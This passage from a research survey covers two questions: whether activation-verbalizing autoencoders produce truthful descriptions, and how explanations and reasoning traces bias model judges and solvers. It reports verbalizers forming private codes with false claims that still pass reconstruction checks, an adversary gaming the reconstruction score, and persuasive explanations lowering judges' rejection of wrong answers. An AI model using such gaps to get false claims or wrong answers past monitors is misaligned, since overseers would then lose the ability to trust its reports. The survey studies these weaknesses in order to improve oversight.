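for some small threshold τ. The descriptions scored 0.84 overall. Yet only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and between 1.6% and 4.2% at the other thresholds. Paraphrasing did little harm, but masking the content words ruined the reconstruction. The general subject of the text seems to provide most of the score.

The 2% is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected only 28% of topics known to be in the activation. Grounding also shows only that the reconstructor uses a claim, not that the claim is true.

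Dingeto trained small autoencoders on stories and marketplace texts generated from templates, so that every fact was known and claims that were grounded but false could be identified. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer wrote something false and the reconstructor relied on it. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the facts expressed in code, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't due to the new reconstructor being worse overall.

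An independently trained reconstructor is therefore a useful test for private codes, but not for truth in general, since two reconstructors can both ignore the same false claim.

### Checking claims against the activation

A probe can check a claim without using the reconstructor. In the artificial texts, Dingeto trained one probe for each fact and flagged a claim whenever a confident probe contradicted it. Every flag was correct, but the probes caught only 27 of 733 false claims about facts that the activation could have contained. For most facts, the probe couldn't read the activation well enough to be confident.

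Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model. During training, simple predictors try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their error becomes part of the model's own loss:

L = L_language + w · L_predictors

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and w weights the second. The model then learns to keep these facts easy to read. In the artificial texts, new verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

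The results were more mixed for Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on real text. The verbalizer's claims that a chosen word had appeared were correct 44% of the time with RECAP and 6% without it. A new probe did better, ranking a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time with RECAP and 82.3% without it. Dingeto also simulated an adversary that replaced true words in a description with false ones while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The adversary removed about 87% of the score's usual penalty for a false word. The probe still ranked true claims above these false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but 51% without it, which is no better than chance.

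This seems a promising way to check claims, but it covers only those we list in advance, and it can't be added to a finished model without further training. A fact can also be present in an activation without affecting the answer. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

### Telling a true account from a close false one

Denamganaï tested whether an outside reader can use the descriptions. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of a conversation, then made up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A judge model read the autoencoder's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and chose the account that the description supported.

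The score is the share of false accounts that the true one beats. Since the edits might reveal which account was true, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from another conversation as a baseline, then divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible, as Mayne and colleagues did. With descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B, the judge scored 0.615 against a baseline of 0.563, which is 0.052 / 0.437, or about 12% of the possible improvement. The table compares this result with those of a judge given the conversation itself and a probe given the activation. In the first column, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. In the last, the true account was reworded so that it no longer shared its phrasing with the false ones.

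| Evidence | Score against other conversations | Score against close false accounts | Gain against close false accounts | Gain after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.970 | 0.999 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Activation, read by a probe | 0.857 | 0.658 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The descriptions were good for identifying the conversation but poor for distinguishing true claims about it from close false ones. Descriptions of Gemma 3 12B did better, with a gain of about 26%, but still did far worse than the conversation itself. A private code between a describer and its reconstructor doesn't explain the failure, because Gemma's reconstructor distinguished the accounts about as well as Qwen's own when given Qwen's descriptions. Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage on its own partner's descriptions, but rewording them removed it.

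The verbalizer may not be at fault here, because a single activation may not contain every detail of a conversation, and the probe didn't recover much either. An overseer who has the conversation can check these claims directly. The data processing inequality gives a reason to use activations to learn about the target model instead. They depend on the model's parameters as well as its input, so they can contain information about the model that the conversation doesn't.

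Denamganaï's second experiment tests for information of this kind. The target answered multiple-choice questions containing hints, such as a professor's opinion, and the judge had to decide whether the hint had caused the answer. The correct verdict came from running the target without the hint. Linear probes could partly distinguish answers caused by the hint from those that weren't, ranking them correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and Qwen's descriptions did not help the judge.

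This failure is more serious because the verbalizer left out information that the activation contained and that an overseer would want. But the experiment covers only one token, and descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint.

### Rewarding true claims

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found a case where descriptions did help a receiver. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The text contained the same evidence, but Qwen3-8B could not use it in that form to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so using a stronger model to read the text may be a simpler solution.

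Bazzani and Mossing then fed activations from 28 layers and from earlier tokens to the verbalizer. For the last 50 training steps, they also had a judge reward true claims about the text and penalize false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false.

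The changes didn't improve the verbalizer's ability to show whether a hint had misled the model. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders didn't help predict the effects of editing a prompt. Denamganaï's probes suggest that activations do contain some of this information, at least for hints and in other models.

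More training did not reliably help either. Every ability that Bazzani and Mossing measured improved over the first 100 steps. By step 500, reconstruction was still improving, but the descriptions had become worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer.

### Testing a description by changing the model

Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors separate the part of a description that identifies a state from any claim about what the state does, and treat any such claim as a hypothesis until an experiment supports it. They also want auditors to report how often the checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the claims that cannot be checked.

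The reconstructor can help test a single claim in a description. We edit the claim, rebuild an activation from each version of the description, and subtract one activation from the other. If the difference is negligible, the reconstruction score is not evidence for that claim. Otherwise, we add the difference to the target model's real activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

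Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Claude's activation at the end of a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". The description mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to Claude's original activation. Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made Claude give odd numbers much more often.

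These experiments are the best evidence that some descriptions capture information the model uses. They support the developers' more modest claim that the descriptions are a good source of hypotheses, but they don't justify using a reconstruction score to certify that a particular sentence is accurate. Šekrst and Geld point out that even when an edit succeeds, Claude may have responded to the altered activation as it would to a new instruction, so the result doesn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards. Similarly, when Claude seems to suspect it is being tested, an edit might change how it behaves without showing what it had believed.

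## When do explanations mislead the model that reads them?

An explanation usually argues for one answer. Suppose the explainer wrongly says that our patient is not in shock, and adds, "Fever explains her fast pulse, and confusion is common in feverish older people." Both claims are reasonable, but a judge that can interpret a blood pressure of 86/50 and a capillary refill time of five seconds should still reject the answer. If the judge can't interpret those signs, it has to rely mostly on how convincing the explanation sounds.

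That is evidence only if right answers get convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

Suppose an explainer can write a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A judge that was 50% sure an answer was right should be only about 51% sure after reading a convincing explanation. If its confidence rises much more than this, it will accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Explanations can also mislead models that predict the explainer's behaviour. In Mayne and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-5.2's stated principle about driverless cars pointed to the wrong prediction.

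### Fourteen judges

Cai and colleagues kept each image, question and answer fixed, varied only the explanation, and found that most of the models judging the answers became too willing to accept them. Their main test has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 96 wrongly and 84 correctly, and also wrote the explanations. Fourteen models then judged its answers without seeing the correct ones. The table shows the average share of answers they rejected.

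| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning trace for another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The judges missed more wrong answers when they had an explanation, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Most of the harm therefore does not show up in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Gemma 3 27B caught fewer wrong answers, yet its accuracy rose.

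Explanations also reversed some confident verdicts. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time after reading a supporting explanation. The options were in random order, so some verdicts would have changed anyway, but with the empty text the judge accepted such answers only 10% of the time.

The empty text was a paragraph about carefully examining "all relevant factors", with no content specific to the question. It made judges slightly stricter, so the presence of an explanation alone doesn't account for the effect. The mismatched traces made the judges much stricter, and they rejected more than half of the right answers. This is also a mistake, because their task was to judge the answer, and an irrelevant explanation doesn't make it wrong.

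Two judges did not follow the pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected two to six more wrong answers out of 96 when given explanations, but it became stricter by the same amount with the empty text, so the content seems to have made no difference. GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the empty text also helped. On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, explanations lowered Luna's rejection of wrong answers from 75% to 71%.

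Most of these judges could not check the answers well. They answered only 52% of the questions correctly themselves and accepted most of the wrong answers even without an explanation. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. They tested only persuasive explanations on these questions. Judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers without an explanation and about 77% with one. That drop is roughly half the one in the main test, so being able to answer a question only partly protects a judge.

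Explanations misled the judges more often when the evidence was also marked in the image. In the everyday scenes, the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. The rate fell to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named.

### Willingness and ability

A judge may accept more wrong answers because it accepts all answers more readily, or because it has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes. In the standard model, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarizes, a judge accepts an answer whenever the evidence for it exceeds a threshold. The strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another, with a lower centre, for wrong answers. *Discriminability*, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves,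 measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means that the judge is biased towards accepting.

We can calculate both from the two rejection rates. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve to its left, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. The threshold lies c + d′/2 above the centre for wrong answers and c − d′/2 above the centre for right ones. Therefore

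z(wrong answers rejected) = c + d′/2
z(right answers rejected) = c − d′/2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives d′, and averaging them gives c. For Cai and colleagues' average rates:

| | z(wrong rejected) | z(right rejected) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.192 | −0.729 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Reasoning trace | −0.565 | −1.190 | 0.63 | −0.88 |

The threshold moved a long way towards acceptance, while the distance between the curves hardly changed. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge and then averaged them, which gives slightly different values of −0.45 for the threshold (c) and +0.09 for the distance (d′). The threshold moved towards acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges.

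The evidence about d′ is less certain. For reasoning traces, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.10 to +0.31, and a gain of 0.31 would be more than half the starting value. The explanations might therefore have helped the judges somewhat, but the experiment was too small to tell.

A d′ of 0.54 is also very low. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, even the best threshold would produce only about 61% correct verdicts. If these judges were stricter, they would catch more errors but also reject many more right answers.

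Signal detection theory describes language models only approximately. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the theory's central assumption, that changes meant to affect willingness don't affect ability. Across 14 comparisons, the criterion, which measures willingness, shifted reliably every time, but d′, which measures ability, also shifted in three.

### Judges that read only text

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, compared judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the reasoning trace behind it. On 500 factual questions, Qwen3-8B's answers were right just 23.2% of the time. The table shows three of the ten judges. (The last three columns follow from the paper's error rates.)

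| Judge and what it saw | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer | 58.2% | 50.3% | 15.5% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer and trace | 33.2% | 14.3% | 4.3% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answer | 63.4% | 54.9% | 8.6% | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answer and trace | 76.2% | 76.6% | 25.0% | 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer | 75.8% | 71.4% | 9.5% | 1.88 |
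| Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer and trace | 84.0% | 92.4% | 44.0% | 1.59 |

Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every answer when it had the trace. DeepSeek and Claude gave more correct verdicts with the trace, and Tu and colleagues conclude that stronger judges can partly use it as evidence. But most of the answers were wrong, so a judge could improve its score just by rejecting more of them. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%, more than DeepSeek did with the trace. Neither model's d′, which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, rose with the trace, so this dataset gives little reason to think that the traces improved that ability.

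On GSM8K, by contrast, seeing the traces made Qwen3-8B look like a better judge. Its share of correct verdicts rose from 75.2% to 94.6% because it accepted 99% of the answers, and 94% of the answers were right.

How smoothly a trace read also affected the judges' verdicts. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of Earth's orbit, into the traces for factual questions. Placing the facts at the start of a trace lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. Placing them at the end had much less effect. As with Cai and colleagues' mismatched traces, flaws in the text changed the verdict even though the answer stayed the same. All these judges had to give their verdicts immediately, so judges that reason first might do better.

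Reading more reasoning can also make a judge too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five judges recommendations for restaurants that had to meet several requirements, along with customer reviews. Whenever a recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews showed why. The judges were told that the assistant was sometimes wrong and to check its claims. They rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, even when a reasoning trace included a false statement that the requirement in question had been verified. But they also rejected 39% of the right recommendations when they saw no trace and 60% when they saw a detailed one.

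Some of this suspicion was reasonable, because the reviews were not labelled with the restaurant they were about. Adding labels helped a lot. With the most elaborate trace, the share of right recommendations that Qwen3-Next-80B rejected fell from 96% to 65%. But three of the judges still became stricter as the labelled traces grew more detailed, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did not. Perhaps a trace that lists many checks leads a judge to require proof of each one.

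The two experiments are compatible. Chen and colleagues made every error easy to find, and their judges had a d′ of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 in Cai and colleagues' main test. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, their result therefore doesn't show that traces are harmless when the evidence is missing or hard to interpret.

### Solvers that read a wrong explanation

An explanation can mislead a solver, which has to produce its own answer, just by naming an answer. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a message that named a plausible wrong answer changed many correct answers to wrong ones, whereas "I think that's wrong" made answers less stable without pushing them in any direction. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) showed a model other models' answers without any reasons. When all the other models gave a wrong answer, the share of right answers that the model abandoned rose from 15.6%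 to 62.9%. When they all gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers that it corrected rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

Adding reasons makes both right and wrong advice more effective. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) gave models advice on borderline questions they had already answered, with their first reasoning repeated in the conversation. A bare note naming a wrong answer led them to abandon 1.9% of their right answers, and adding false reasons raised this to 20.5%. A bare note naming the right answer corrected 23.3% of their wrong answers, and adding true reasons raised this to 71.4%. The two tests used different questions, so the gains aren't exactly comparable, but the models seem to have responded more to true reasons than to false ones.

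That advantage may not hold in a group of models. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined a debate among five models in which 487 changes of answer followed other models' reasoning. Of these, 146 corrected an error, 166 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

A solver may be especially vulnerable if it treats someone else's text as its own reasoning. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) took mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved in all eight attempts and interrupted the models' traces with the beginning of a trace for a different question. The models then solved 74.9% of the problems on average. Better models did not always recover more often. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics scores but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

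This tests distraction, since the inserted text doesn't argue for a wrong answer. But it shows that a model can fail to abandon reasoning unrelated to its question. The same weakness may help explain why Pal and colleagues' receivers converged on wrong values after reading a shared trace. Li and Goyal also gave ten of the models the beginnings of correct traces from stronger models, on problems the ten had solved at most once in eight attempts. With these beginnings, none solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that were this hard for all ten.

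### Instructions to the receiver

Cai and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the instructions of ten judges. The table shows the results with reasoning traces. (The values of d′ and c again come from the average rates.)

| Instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace, no added instruction | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Trace, no added instruction | 24.1% | 9.8% | 0.59 | −1.00 |
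| Be conservative in accepting | 30.8% | 13.7% | 0.59 | −0.80 |
| Find your own answer first | 26.8% | 11.2% | 0.60 | −0.92 |
| The explanation may bias you | 24.3% | 10.9% | 0.54 | −0.96 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 24.8% | 11.0% | 0.55 | −0.95 |
| Summarize the explanation first | 22.8% | 10.5% | 0.51 | −1.00 |

Asking the judges to be cautious worked best, but it moved the threshold only about two-fifths of the way back and did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The effect also varied widely between models. Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 27.1% to 50.0%, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell slightly.

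Having judges find their own answer first sounds more promising because it gives them something to compare with the explanation, but this experiment was a weak test of the idea. The prompt told the judges to output only their verdict, and the researchers set any built-in reasoning to its lowest level, so the judges had little or no room to work out an answer. In a separate experiment, six judges reasoned step by step before giving their verdict. Explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points without the reasoning.

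We could also try to set the threshold by telling the judge what share of answers are right. If the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77. In *Represented but misread*, the models' log-odds moved by 6% to 51% of this amount before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After that training, five of the six models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. A stated share can therefore change a judge's threshold, but we would have to measure the effect on answers whose correctness we know.

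The simplest precaution is to show the judge only the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or summarizing the trace for susceptible judges, and Cai and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that this would make judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the judge does see an explanation, it should at least be separate from the answer. When Cai and colleagues combined them in one response, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points instead of about 14.

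A solver that needs the reasoning can't use this precaution, but training might make it more robust. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains models to continue from the beginnings of failed attempts, so that they learn to recover from early mistakes. Li and Goyal found that reinforcement learning improved recovery after imitating other models' traces had stopped helping. They also found that models trained on a teacher's traces inherited the teacher's poor recovery, even when every trace was correct.

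### Checking the answer instead of the argument

A judge can test some answers without relying on their explanations. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a judge evaluating a computer program can run code to look for an input on which the program fails. One valid failing input proves the program wrong, however good its explanation sounds, but finding none doesn't prove it right because the judge may have missed one.

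*OpenComputer* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a checking program on 120 computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet. The judge read the trace of the model's reasoning and actions to decide which screenshots to inspect, while the program examined the resulting files and settings directly. The judge agreed with human verdicts on 95 tasks and the program on 113. Some mistakes are almost invisible in a screenshot, such as two values typed into one cell instead of separate cells. The program's advantage depends on someone writing a suitable check for each task.

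Many questions have no such check, but a receiver can still examine an argument step by step. *Theoria* (2026) certifies an answer only if it can express the reasoning as a series of acceptable steps. The model that wrote the answers was right on 83.8% of 185 problems. Theoria certified 105 of its answers, of which 92.4% were right, and declined 22 of its 30 wrong answers. It also declined 58 of the 155 right ones, so such checking is most useful where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than declining a right one.
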